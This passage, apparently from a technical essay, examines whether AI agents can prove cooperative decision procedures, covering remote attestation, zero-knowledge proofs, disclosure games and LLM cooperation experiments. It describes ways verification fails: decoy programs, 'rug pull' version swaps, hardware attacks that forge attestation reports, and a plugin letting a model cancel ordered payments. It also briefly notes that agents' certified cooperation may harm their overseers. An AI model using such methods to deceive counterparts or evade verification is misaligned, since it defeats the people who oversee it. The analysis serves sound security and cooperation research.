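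In Stiennon's notation, an agent A1 can prove any number of true statements about a program A2 that it has written, but cooperation also requires evidence that A1 and A2 are the same. Without that evidence there is a binding gap, because the certificate may be true of one program while a different program, or something outside it, determines what happens. The purchasing firm could then certify a cooperative program, leave it unused and make any move it liked, and the sales agent would see no difference. Because these deviations are undetectable, Duclaux and colleagues' theorem implies that even a flawless proof of K would not make cooperation an equilibrium.

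### From the certificate to the outcome

A K-certificate benefits the supplier only if it describes the firm's agent, the firm runs that program, the program controls the payment, and the payment lasts.

The certificate may describe a decoy. A firm could write the four-line program for K in a few minutes, certify it and make its purchases with a different program. A cryptographic commitment prevents the firm from swapping the hidden program for another under the same fingerprint, but a firm that commits to the decoy from the start doesn't need to swap. The supplier can make this riskier for the firm by putting the fingerprint into the order that both firms sign. If a different program turns out to have handled the order, the supplier has a false statement signed by the firm.

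Even if the certificate describes the right program, the server may be running a later version. The firm might certify version 4.0 on Monday and install 4.1 on Tuesday to fix an unrelated bug. The change can also be an attack. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) describes the "rug pull", in which an attacker supplies a useful agent, waits until others have approved it and then changes its behaviour. The paper recommends accepting only a specific version, identified by its hash, and checking each new version before approving it. It also recommends continuous monitoring, because analysing the code in advance can't prove that an agent is safe.

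An agent built on a language model can change without a new version, because somebody edits its instructions or it connects to a new tool. For example, `act`, the short program that handles certified cases, might stay the same while a new plugin gives the language model direct access to the firm's bank account. The model could then cancel payments that `act` has ordered.

The next failures occur between the program's decision and the payment. `act` may return C and an accounts clerk may then stop the transfer. Suppliers can't expect firms to give up such overrides, because a clerk can catch a fraud that the program missed. The purchasing agent might also pass the order to a sub-agent that decides which invoices to pay this week. K covers only the purchasing agent's program, so the sub-agent would need its own certificate or have to be a simple program that carries out every instruction it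 receives.

Finally, the firm can act outside the protocol. It might pay the full price and dispute the charge with its card company the next day, or have a sister company withhold the same amount on another order. In either case, the supplier loses the money even though the certified program cooperated.

### The device and its surroundings

An electricity company can test a meter thoroughly and seal it. The tests give good reason to trust the meter, but they can't rule out a cable that bypasses it. To check for one, the company has to inspect the house or know something about the people who live there.

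Relying on a K-certificate also takes both kinds of trust. Experts can examine the proof checker line by line. But a better checker doesn't make the clerk any more predictable, so the supplier uses audits, contracts and past dealings to learn about the checker's surroundings, which include the clerk, the plugin and the card company.

As a remedy, Stiennon suggests combining secure enclaves, which are protected areas inside a computer, with secure boot, which lets the computer start only approved software. Because the chip might differ from its published design, Stiennon adds audits of chip factories and probabilistically checkable proofs about the chips' designs, which a verifier can check by reading a few randomly chosen bits. Together, these measures could show which program is running on which chip, but they would not stop the firm from disputing the charge afterwards.

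### How a computer shows what it is running

Engineers also call enclaves and similar protected areas trusted execution environments. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* explains that people increasingly send data to computers they don't control, and that these environments are meant to keep the data private and unaltered and to carry out the computation correctly. Current server hardware from Intel, AMD and Nvidia can protect a whole virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) or a graphics processor.

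Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what such an environment is running. For the two agents, it would work like this:

1. **Measurement:** The purchasing firm's server loads software into the protected environment, and the hardware calculates a hash of it. If the firm changes one character, the hash changes.
2. **Challenge:** The sales agent sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
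3. **Signature:** The hardware produces a report with the measurement, the nonce and a short field that the running software can fill in. It signs the report with a secret key that the manufacturer has certified.
4. **Check:** The sales agent verifies the signature, makes sure that the report contains its nonce and compares the measurement with the one it expects.

The nonce makes the report fresh. Without it, the firm could request a report on Monday, replace the program on Tuesday and send Monday's report to a supplier on Wednesday.

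The sales agent also has to know which measurement to expect, although it can't see the purchasing agent's code. The firm could solve this with a short public program, the loader. The sales agent reads the loader's code and calculates the loader's measurement. The loader computes a cryptographic commitment to the hidden program, writes the commitment into the report's free field and runs only that program. The sales agent can compare this commitment with the one in the K-certificate. If they match, the certificate describes the program that the loader started.

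The loader could also secure some of the steps between decision and payment. It would create a signing key inside the protected environment and include the public half in the report. If the firm's bank accepts only payment orders signed with this key, and refuses instructions even from the clerk, the firm can't send the report and then let a different program pay.

A measurement describes the software at the moment it starts. It stays the same if the program later reads new instructions or downloads a tool. So the proof of K has to cover whatever the program might read, and the loader has to prevent the program from adding code.

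Attestation also doesn't reliably show which machine is at the other end of a connection. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden studied a protocol that combines attestation with the encryption used on the web. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, an attacker can let a client verify a legitimate server, then divert the client's data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The weakness affects real products, including Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp. A sales agent could similarly verify the right program but end up negotiating with a different one.

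### Attacks by people who can touch the machine

The signed report is only as trustworthy as the hardware that signs it. In October 2025, researchers published several attacks that place a small device between a server's processor and its memory. One, Battering RAM, lets a dishonest cloud provider or an insider with limited physical access compromise remote attestation (The Hacker News, 2025). Another, WireTap, can extract the secret keys that sign attestation reports for Intel's enclaves. Both attacks worked only on servers with an older type of memory.

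TEE.fail extended the threat to servers with current memory, using equipment that costs under $1,000. According to The Hacker News, the researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. With such a key, an attacker can sign a report that software ran in a protected environment when it did not. The researchers also showed that attackers could run AI workloads without the protections that Nvidia's attestation is meant to confirm.

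Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope for its products. AMD stated in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, for the same reason. Arm gave a similar answer about Battering RAM. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat secure enclaves are supposed to protect against.

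Schneier's point is decisive for the supplier because the purchasing firm owns the server, can open it at any time and would profit from a false report. A cloud provider would risk its whole business by attacking its customers' machines, but the purchasing firm would not run that risk by tampering with its own equipment in its own building.

A further attack, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), followed in September 2026. The researchers built a device from parts costing $159 that makes a processor accept outdated memory contents as current. On one of Intel's systems, they started a virtual machine with a backdoor and gave it the measurement of a legitimate one. The hardware then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. An attacker needs control of the server's software and one brief visit to install the device.

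After the earlier attacks, Intel pointed out that a stronger memory-protection mode can add protection. De Meulemeester and colleagues find that this mode would still let attackers forge the measurement of their own virtual machine. A purchasing firm could use such a forgery to pass off another program as its certified one. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that no simple software patch is feasible, and that Intel and AMD again place the attack outside their threat models. The effect on AMD's system is more limited.

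Manufacturers do fix flaws that attackers can exploit without touching the machine. In April 2026, researchers disclosed Fabricked, a method that let a malicious cloud host forge attestation reports on AMD servers using only software. AMD responded with firmware updates, according to Tom's Hardware, so the supplier should also check that the report comes from a machine with current firmware.

The firm could address the physical threat by running its agent in a data centre that neither side controls. The supplier would then have to trust the operator's staff and security instead of the purchasing firm. De Meulemeester and colleagues list insiders, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways someone might still reach the hardware. The firm would also take on a new risk, because a successful attack at the data centre could expose its price limit and its model's weights.

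These attacks affect the evidence that the firm is running the certified program, but the proof of K still holds for that program.

### What existing agent systems certify

Developers of agent systems have worked on several parts of this chain, but mostly to control what an agent may access or do. They most often start with identity. In Budzyn and colleagues' architecture, each agent has an identifier and can prove that it controls the matching secret key. A trusted issuer signs credentials that list the agent's attributes and its permissions, which last only as long as the task. The sales agent could use these credentials to confirm that it is dealing with the purchasing firm's agent and that the agent may spend up to 100, but not that the agent will pay.

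In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) proposes certificates that also cover an agent's tools. Each certificate identifies the agent's model and contains a hash of the agent's complete list of tools, including their versions, code and permissions. Before the agent gets access to anything, the verifier recalculates the hash from the current list. If an agent certified to write and test code acquires a web browser, the new hash doesn't match, and the agent loses access until a person or organisation approves the change. Zhou contrasts this with BAID, a system that ties an agent's identity to its program code. That code doesn't change when the agent discovers a new tool, so its BAID credential remains valid.

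Zhou's certificates would detect the plugin that reaches the firm's bank account, but they leave two gaps. For a closed-source tool, the hash covers only the public description, so the tool's owner could change the code without changing the hash. Zhou also excludes conversation history, memories and user instructions because they change with every interaction, so the certificate would remain valid even if a user told the agent to delay all payments.

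The certificates also limit delegation. A sub-agent can't receive more authority than the agent that appoints it, and a counter restricts how many further levels of delegation it can create. But these limits don't show how the sub-agent will act. To verify that an agent used its declared model, Zhou suggests either secure hardware or replay, in which a verifier runs the model again on the recorded input and compares the outputs. If an agent passes n randomly chosen replay checks, its rate of undetected divergence is at most 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted risk of error. With 100 checks and an α of 5%, this is about 3%.

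Replay works only if a model gives nearly the same output each time it receives the same input. Zhou compared nine models from seven providers and found that their consistency varied by a factor of 5.8. Zhou also proved that one unverifiable agent in the middle of a chain breaks verification for every agent after it. If the purchasing agent and the bank's agent are both verifiable but the treasury agent between them isn't, the supplier can't trace the payment decision from start to finish.

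Authorization evidence concerns a single request. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) defines a zero-knowledge proof that a particular agent's request satisfies a particular policy in a particular context. The purchasing agent could prove that paying 70 to this supplier complies with its firm's rules, without revealing the private information the rules depend on. It couldn't use the proof for a different request, and a gateway that records nonces would reject the same proof if it were used again. The paper's prototype covers the agent's identity and its planned actions, but not yet the context.

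Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández acknowledge that the proof doesn't establish the agent's reasoning or intent. It also doesn't guarantee that the agent carries out the approved request, because the proof is complete before the agent acts. For example, the gateway might authorise a payment of 70, and the agent's software might then send 60. They consider this gap structural and leave it as an open problem. To close it, something trustworthy has to operate at the moment of execution, such as secure hardware or a verifiable receipt for the action.

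### Proofs about private values

*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes how one agent can prove a simple fact about a private value to another. In the main example, a trading agent has to show that a client's $7.35 million order doesn't exceed $10 million. The agent sends the verifier a cryptographic commitment to the order amount. The verifier can use this and the public limit to calculate a commitment to the difference, $2.65 million, without learning the amount or the difference. The agent then proves that neither number is negative. For an order of $12.5 million, the difference would be −$2.5 million, and no valid proof would exist.

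The proof takes 6.2 milliseconds to produce and 1.0 millisecond to check on one ordinary virtual processor, and it is 608 bytes long. Agents could therefore use such proofs during a transaction. For comparison, Gopalakrishna cites about 15 minutes to prove a single inference by a 13-billion-parameter language model. The system behaved as intended in eleven adversarial experiments, including attempts to alter a proof, reuse it for another order and register a looser limit. Gopalakrishna describes the attempts at random forgery as a test of the implementation, since the proofs' security depends on established cryptography.

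A valid proof can still be misleading. The trading agent could commit to $7.35 million while the firm's database lists the order at $12.5 million. The proof concerns the committed value and doesn't connect that value to the firm's official record, a problem Gopalakrishna calls the source-integrity gap. One solution is to have the database sign the commitment and to produce the proof next to the database, so that the agent never handles the value.

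A distant verifier would still need to know which program read the record. Gopalakrishna therefore ties the proof to an attestation in both directions:

- The attestation's free field contains a hash of the commitment, the rule, the nonce and a reference to the order. Nobody can attach the attestation to a different value or order.
- The proof's challenge depends on a hash of the attestation. Nobody can attach the proof to a different attestation.

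The attestation and the proof use the same nonce, which prevents an attacker from combining a fresh attestation with an old proof. The organisation that sets the limit also signs the measurement of the program allowed to produce the proof.

So far, Gopalakrishna has tested this link only with a simulated attestation authority whose secret key anyone could derive. The tests show that the steps fit together, but not that the link is secure against someone who controls the machine. Real hardware would add a document several kilobytes long and some checking time, which hasn't been measured. Every rebuild of the program would also change its measurement, so the organisation would have to approve the new measurement. An early version of the software rejected every proof whenever no approved measurement existed, because one side included the attestation in its calculation and the other didn't, so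 both sides have to agree on whether a proof includes an attestation.

An attested program also depends on what it receives. The protected environment may have to communicate through a host computer that the verifier doesn't trust. An encrypted connection to the database prevents the host from reading or changing the data, but the host can still delay or block it. Gopalakrishna treats this as an availability problem. For K, blocking data also allows the cheating described earlier, in which the purchasing firm filters out the supplier's certificate. If the supplier's program waited for a signed receipt, the supplier could block that too.

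A K-certificate could use a simpler version of the two-way link. The attestation only needs to contain the commitment to the running program, because the proof of K holds for that program whenever it runs. Making the proof depend on the attestation as well would require a new proof for every nonce. That is practical when a proof takes 6.2 milliseconds, but not when it takes 15 minutes or more, as the zero-knowledge proofs checked with Lean did.

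Of the certificates in the table, only a K-certificate establishes how an agent decides.

| Evidence | What it establishes | Does it concern a decision procedure? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and task credentials (Budzyn and colleagues) | Who operates the agent and what it may do | No |
| Capability certificate (Zhou) | Which model and tools the agent has | Only its components, not how it decides |
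| Authorization proof (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández) | One request satisfies a policy | No |
| Predicate proof (Gopalakrishna) | One committed value satisfies a rule | No |
| Predicate proof with attestation (Gopalakrishna) | The same, and which program produced the commitment | Only which program it is, not how it decides |
| K-certificate | How a program treats every holder of a valid K-certificate | Yes |

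The other certificates can still support a K-certificate. Zhou's certificate would reveal a new tool, and an attestation can identify the running program. Gopalakrishna's system covers actions by rejecting any protected request that arrives without a valid proof, but this works only if the agent has no other way to make the request.

### How one weak link undoes a strong proof

The sales agent gains by accepting a certificate if the probability p that its partner cooperates exceeds the break-even value of 1/3. Suppose the partner cooperates if every link holds and defects if any link fails. Then p is the product of the links' reliabilities, each calculated assuming the earlier links have held. In the illustrative numbers below, the two firms differ only in how easily someone can override the program.

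| Link | Firm with few overrides | Firm with frequent overrides |
|---|---|---|
| The certificate is true of the firm's program | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| The firm runs that program | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The program's decision becomes the action | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| The action has the agreed outcome | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Probability of cooperation, p** | **0.81** | **0.27** |
| **Sales agent's average payoff, 3p − 1** | **1.43** | **−0.19** |

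The sales agent should accept the first firm's certificate and reject the second's, although the proofs are equally good. Even if the second firm made its proof certain, p would still be 0.27. If the firm instead halved its overrides, so that the third link held 65% of the time, p would rise to 0.59 and the average payoff to 0.76.

Several moderately weak links can lower p as much as one very weak link. Four links that are each 76% reliable only just reach the break-even value together. Delegation adds links. If the first firm's payment had to pass through four sub-agents, each 80% reliable, p would fall from 0.81 to 0.33, and the sales agent would gain nothing by cooperating. A larger loss from being cheated also raises the break-even value. If the loss were 10 instead of 1, p would have to exceed 5/6, and even the first firm would fall short.

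These figures hold only if failures are accidental, but a dishonest firm can choose where to cheat. It has no reason to forge a proof or open its server if a clerk can cancel the payment. If cancelling always works and has no consequences, the third link is only as reliable as the firm's willingness to let the payment go through, and the supplier already had to judge that before it saw the certificate. An escrow account that pays whenever the attested program gives the order could remove the clerk's power, but nobody at the firm could then stop a payment the program ordered by mistake.

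## When agents would offer, demand or refuse a certificate

A firm that can certify its agent may still decide not to, because the proof costs money and may reveal something the firm wants to hide. The decision also depends on what other agents conclude from a missing certificate. If certificates are cheap and everyone knows that the firm could supply one, other agents will suspect that it has something to hide.

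### Why silence counts against an agent

Suppose there are three equally common kinds of purchasing agent, which pay in full on 90%, 40% and 20% of orders. A firm can certify its agent's true rate but not a false one. Suppliers grant credit in proportion to the rate they expect, so an expected rate of 90% gets a firm credit worth 90.

1. If no firm certifies, suppliers expect the average rate and grant every firm 50.
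2. A 90% firm does better by certifying, because it then gets 90.
3. The firms that are still silent now average 30%, so suppliers grant them 30. A 40% firm does better by certifying and getting 40.
4. Only the 20% firms stay silent, and suppliers can work out their rate from that.

Economists call this process unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described it in 1981. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, Titova and Zhang (2025) point out that unravelling depends on the recipient being able to respond to small differences, as a supplier does when it adjusts a credit limit. It can fail if the recipient has only two options.

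For example, suppose the supplier can only accept or decline an order. It earns 2 if the firm pays, loses 1 if the firm doesn't, and earns 0 by declining. If every firm is silent, the average chance of payment is 50%, so accepting earns 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 on average and the supplier accepts everyone. A 90% firm then gains nothing from a certificate, and its silence helps the 20% firms get accepted. But if the 90% firms certify anyway, accepting a silent firm loses 0.1 on average. The supplier then declines silent firms, so the 40% firms have to certify too if they want to be accepted. Both outcomes are equilibria, so whether firms certify may depend on what suppliers have come to expect.

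### How cost and doubt stop the process

Unravelling may stop early even when suppliers can adjust their credit limits. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give two reasons from earlier research: disclosure may be costly, and the recipient may not know whether the other side can disclose. The table shows both in the example with three kinds of firm.

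| Firm's payment rate | Free certificates, every firm able | Certificates cost 30 | Free certificates, half of firms able |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Certifies, gets 90 | Certifies, keeps 60 | Gets 90 if able to certify, otherwise 42 |
| 40% | Certifies, gets 40 | Stays silent, gets 30 | Stays silent, gets 42 |
| 20% | Stays silent, gets 20 | Stays silent, gets 30 | Stays silent, gets 42 |

If certifying costs 30, a 40% firm would keep only 10, so it prefers to stay silent and be taken for an average silent firm. It would certify at a cost of 5, because it would keep 35.

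In the last column, some firms are silent because they cannot prove their rate. For example, a firm's agent might be a neural network that no present tool can verify. Half of the 90% firms are silent for this reason, which raises the average rate of silent firms to 42%. A 40% firm would therefore lose by revealing its true rate.

Honest firms that can't certify do worse as certification spreads. If nine in ten firms could certify, the 40% firms would certify too, and the average rate among silent firms would fall to 27.5%. A reliable firm with an unverifiable agent would then get 27.5 instead of 42, although its behaviour hadn't changed.

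### When to demand a certificate

A supplier that insists on certificates turns away these honest firms along with the cheats. Suppose a share h of firms always pay, the rest never do, and half of the honest firms can supply a perfect certificate. With the same payoffs as before, dealing with everyone earns the supplier an average of 3h − 1 per firm. Insisting on certificates earns 2 from half of the honest firms and nothing from everyone else, for an average of h. So the supplier should insist only if fewer than half of all firms are honest. At h = 0.8, insisting earns 0.8 and dealing with everyone earns 1.4. At h = 0.4, the figures are 0.4 and 0.2.

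This calculation assumes h is fixed, but h would fall if no supplier asked for certificates, because cheating would then be more profitable. The supplier could instead ask a random selection of firms. If it asks more than one in three, a cheat earns less on average than the 2 that an honest firm with a certificate gets.

### Disclosure with conditions attached

Sometimes a firm could prove something in its favour but would harm itself by doing so. DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this with two countries on the verge of war. Country 1 offers country 2 a share of a disputed territory, and they fight if country 2 refuses. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak. It could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. Country 1 could then attack that point, which it would find too risky to attempt without knowing the location.

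Suppose the territory is worth 1 and war costs each side 0.1. Country 2 wins with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, so it expects 0.7 or 0.2 from war and accepts any offer at least that good. Country 1 believes country 2 has a 20% chance of being strong. If country 1 offers 0.2, a weak country 2 accepts and a strong one fights, which gives country 1 an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66. An offer of 0.7 would always avoid war but leave country 1 with 0.3, so it offers 0.2.

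The next table shows what happens if country 2 is in fact strong. If country 1 attacks the weak point, it gains a further 0.1 and country 2 loses 0.3.

| What a strong country 2 does | Result | Country 1 gets | Country 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses inspection | War | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Admits inspectors without conditions | Offer of 0.7, then an attack on the weak point | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Admits inspectors only if country 1 has committed to a peaceful division | Agreed shares of 0.25 and 0.75, no attack | 0.25 | 0.75 |

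Country 2 refuses unconditional inspection, and the countries fight. Conditional disclosure leaves both better off than war, but country 1 must commit to the terms before it learns anything, because afterwards it would prefer to attack. If country 2 turns out to be weak, the agreed division can give country 2 the same 0.2 as before, so country 1 averages 0.69 under the agreement instead of 0.66.

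DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a general theorem about such arrangements. An outcome is possible in equilibrium exactly when it meets two conditions:

- The players could bring it about if they shared all their private information and coordinated their moves, possibly with the help of a public random signal.
- Each player, whatever its private information, expects at least as much as it could get if the others cooperated to punish it and kept their own information from it.

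The theorem doesn't require a mediator, but it assumes that players can make their actions and disclosures depend on each other's commitments. It also assumes they can reveal their information in a form that others can verify, so a weak country can't pass itself off as strong. Without verifiable disclosure, an outcome would also have to give nobody a reason to lie, which rules out some efficient agreements.

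Bargaining over a price raises the same difficulty. The two agents, with their limits of 90 and 60, could each reveal their limit only to a program certified to set the price halfway between the two limits, and they would trade at 75. But the limits they reveal would have to be truthful. A firm willing to pay 90 could give its agent a limit of 80 before the negotiation starts, which would lower the price to 70, and a certificate about the program wouldn't detect this.

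In the war example, a zero-knowledge proof would be simpler if a country could express its military strength in a form that suits such a proof. Country 2 could then prove that its army was strong without revealing the weak point. In the price example, the agents need the limits themselves to calculate the midpoint, so they need either conditional disclosure or a joint computation that hides the limits.

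In the theorem's proof, each player discloses only to the exact commitment devices it expects, so the arrangement is as brittle as CliqueBot. DiGiovanni and Clifton also construct a program that extends Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot from moves to disclosures. With a small probability ε, it discloses and cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise, it does so if the other programs do. A player that switches to another program can gain at most u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), where u is the highest payoff in the game. With u = 3 and ε = 0.01, that is about 0.06.

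Programs that read each other's code could also read the private information in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating the code for an agent's strategy from its private data, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a sealed environment. The environment would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything the other side had refused to disclose. Alternatively, each agent could certify that its program follows the agreed terms, so neither would have to read the other's code.

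### Promises that others can check only afterwards

Agents may not need to know how each other's programs work if someone can punish a broken promise. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments that are verifiable ex post, meaning that anyone who observes the game can detect a violation. Courts could enforce these commitments through contracts, or a player that breaks one could lose its reputation.

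In the Prisoner's Dilemma between the two firms, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other firm does. A contract that fines defectors more than 1 on average therefore makes cooperation the better choice. If the court detects only half of all violations, the fine has to exceed 2.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld focus mainly on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to a game that leave every player better off whichever outcome they would otherwise have reached. In their main example, two countries dispute part of a newly navigable seaway. Each can announce its claim or send its navy. Each can also claim the whole seaway, including the other's established waters, but a country that does this alone suffers an international backlash, so by default both claim only the disputed part.

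The countries agree to first write "announce" or "navy" on slips of paper. The slips and some public random numbers then determine what they do. Suppose only country 1 writes "navy". Both countries then claim the whole seaway, one with its navy and the other by announcement. Country 1 sends its navy with probability 2/3, and otherwise country 2 does. The country that sends its navy gets 8 and the other gets −1, so on average country 1 gets 5 and country 2 gets 2.

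| What the countries choose | Payoffs by default | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both "announce" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only country 1 "navy" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Only country 2 "navy" | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each payoff in the last column is 0.6 times the default payoff, plus 2. This doesn't change which choice is better in any situation, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the countries will choose as they would have by default. No country is then worse off in any row, and at least one is better off in each. (Their own table gives −5.5 in the last row, but their formula gives −4, which the countries can achieve by tossing a coin between joint announcements and war.)

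Nobody has to know how either country makes decisions. The countries also don't have to agree on which of them should give way, which they would never do if each expected to get 5. However, somebody has to enforce the result, because a country that loses the draw and gets −1 might prefer to ignore it.

Unlike a contract, a certificate provides evidence before the move and needs no court, but the other side has to verify something about the agent's decision procedure. It suits agents that meet once, can't undo their moves and have no common authority. If a court can recover the money cheaply, a contract is probably better.

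Some properties also can't be enforced afterwards. If a purchasing agent doesn't pay a supplier that has a valid K-certificate, the supplier can show a court the unpaid invoice. But K\* also covers how the agent would treat an unconditional cooperator, and if the agent never met one, no record can show what it would have done.

The two methods can work together. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider agreements in which players act on what they would have done by default. These players must be able to reveal their default choices credibly. When a software agent says what its default choice is, it is making a claim about its program, which a certificate could support.

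### Threats, races and agents that cannot pay

A certificate can make a threat believable as well as a promise. Suppose the purchasing agent is certified never to pay more than 65, although its firm would pay up to 90. Without the certificate, the supplier could hold out for 75, because the firm would rather pay that than lose the deal. With it, the supplier must either accept 65 and gain 5 or walk away with nothing. At 65, the firm gains 25 instead of the 15 it would gain at 75.

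The supplier can do the same by certifying first that it never sells for less than 85. Each side therefore wants to commit first, and may do so before it knows much about the other. If both issue their certificates at the same moment, no price is acceptable to both programs, and they lose a deal worth 30 in total. K avoids this through conditional wording, which requires cooperation with any agent that makes the same commitment.

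An agent can also adopt a rule that makes such threats unprofitable. For example, the supplier could accept the price of 65 with a probability of 59%. The firm would then gain 0.59 × 25 = 14.75 on average, slightly less than the 15 it gains from a price of 75, so it has no reason to make the threat. If the firm makes the threat anyway, the supplier still gains 2.95 on average, whereas it would gain nothing by always refusing. But the firm has to know about the rule before it commits, so the rule doesn't end the race to commit first. The two sides could also disagree about whether 75 is fair.

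Certification may exclude small firms too. A proof that costs 50 pays off over 100 deals but not over 20. Small firms could share the cost because K describes a program, not its owner. If 1,000 firms with 20 deals each used the same certified program, the proof would cost each firm 0.0025 per deal. Each firm would still have to show that it runs the program, and a mistake in the specification would affect all of them. A firm that can't afford even this could put the payment for a deal in escrow instead.

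Certified cooperation between agents may also harm third parties, including the people who are supposed to oversee those agents.

### Language models that read each other's programs

Agents built on language models might not use a certificate as theory predicts. Researchers have tested how these agents respond to several other kinds of information and agreement, including readable code.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* first tested whether models could predict a program's behaviour. The researchers gave the models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs had no comments or informative class names. When the researchers replaced every name in the code with meaningless text, its accuracy fell only to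 84%. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But even a small error rate is a problem if an opponent can write code that the model misreads. A proof checker's reliability doesn't depend on how confusing the program looks. The test also covered only one very simple opponent, whereas K covers every holder of a valid certificate.

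In a second experiment, agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages, and before each new stage, each agent could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. They ran every pairing ten times in two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game played on a grid.

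The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative ones lost only a moderate amount to exploitation. The programs relied most on reading the opponent's code in the first stage, and later mostly responded to what had already happened. Readable code didn't guarantee that honest agents would win when the researchers simulated populations in which more successful types spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In the coin game, the agents that simply maximised their payoff took over.

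### Contracts, mediators and reputations

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four other ways to make cooperation worthwhile. Six language models played the Prisoner's Dilemma and three related games against one another, making more than 50,000 decisions. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. In the table, a score of 0 corresponds to everyone defecting and 1 to everyone cooperating. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which models with higher payoffs became more common.

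| Arrangement | What it adds to the game | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | Players meet again and remember recent moves | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Basic reputation | Players see a new partner's recent games | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Extended reputation | Players also see the histories of the partner's earlier partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
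| Mediation | Players can let a mediator with a published plan move for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | Players can agree on payments that depend on their moves | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that every arrangement can support cooperation in a strong form of equilibrium, except basic reputation, which can support it in a weaker form. The models nevertheless achieved very different results. The models proposed the contracts and mediators and then voted on which to use, so the scores also depend on this procedure.

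The reputation results are the most relevant to certificates, because reputation also provides true information about a partner without forcing anyone to cooperate. The models used this information poorly. Adding more of it lowered the score, and models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediators are easier to understand than reputation. A contract states how the payoffs change, and a mediator leaves the model only the decision whether to delegate, while a reputation requires it to interpret a history and predict what it means.

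By this reasoning, a certificate with a simple accept-or-reject check should be easier to use than a reputation. It resembles mediation because each agent relies on a program with a known conditional rule. But weaker models had difficulty even with mediation. GPT-4o scored 0.24 with it because it often failed to delegate, while the two versions of Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.86. The high score for contracts is weaker evidence for certificates because contracts, unlike certificates, change the payoffs.

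### Similarity scores as a warning

Kundu and colleagues tested random similarity scores and also scores based on the models' real answers. They gave five models 150 questions from each of four test sets and measured how often each pair agreed. The models saw these scores before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player received 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection.

How much the models cooperated depended heavily on who judged their similarity and from what evidence. In the same game, the same models achieved about 73% of the possible gain from cooperation with similarity scores from a set of moral dilemmas, but less than 2% with scores from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. They had agreed less often on the expert questions and treated this as a reason to defect. When they judged the similarity themselves from each other's answers and reasoning on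 the expert questions, they achieved 62%.

Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated even when Kundu and colleagues told them only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. An agent that does this might also trust a partner that claims to have a certificate but can't produce it.

None of these experiments tested a certificate. The programs in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* came without formal proofs, Tewolde and colleagues left games with readable programs for future work, and Kundu and colleagues gave the players a score they could not check. A direct test could give a model a working proof checker and four kinds of partner: one with a valid K-certificate, one with an altered certificate, one with a genuine certificate for an irrelevant property, and one that merely claims to be certified. A model that used certificates properly would run the checker,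 read the specification and cooperate only with the first partner.
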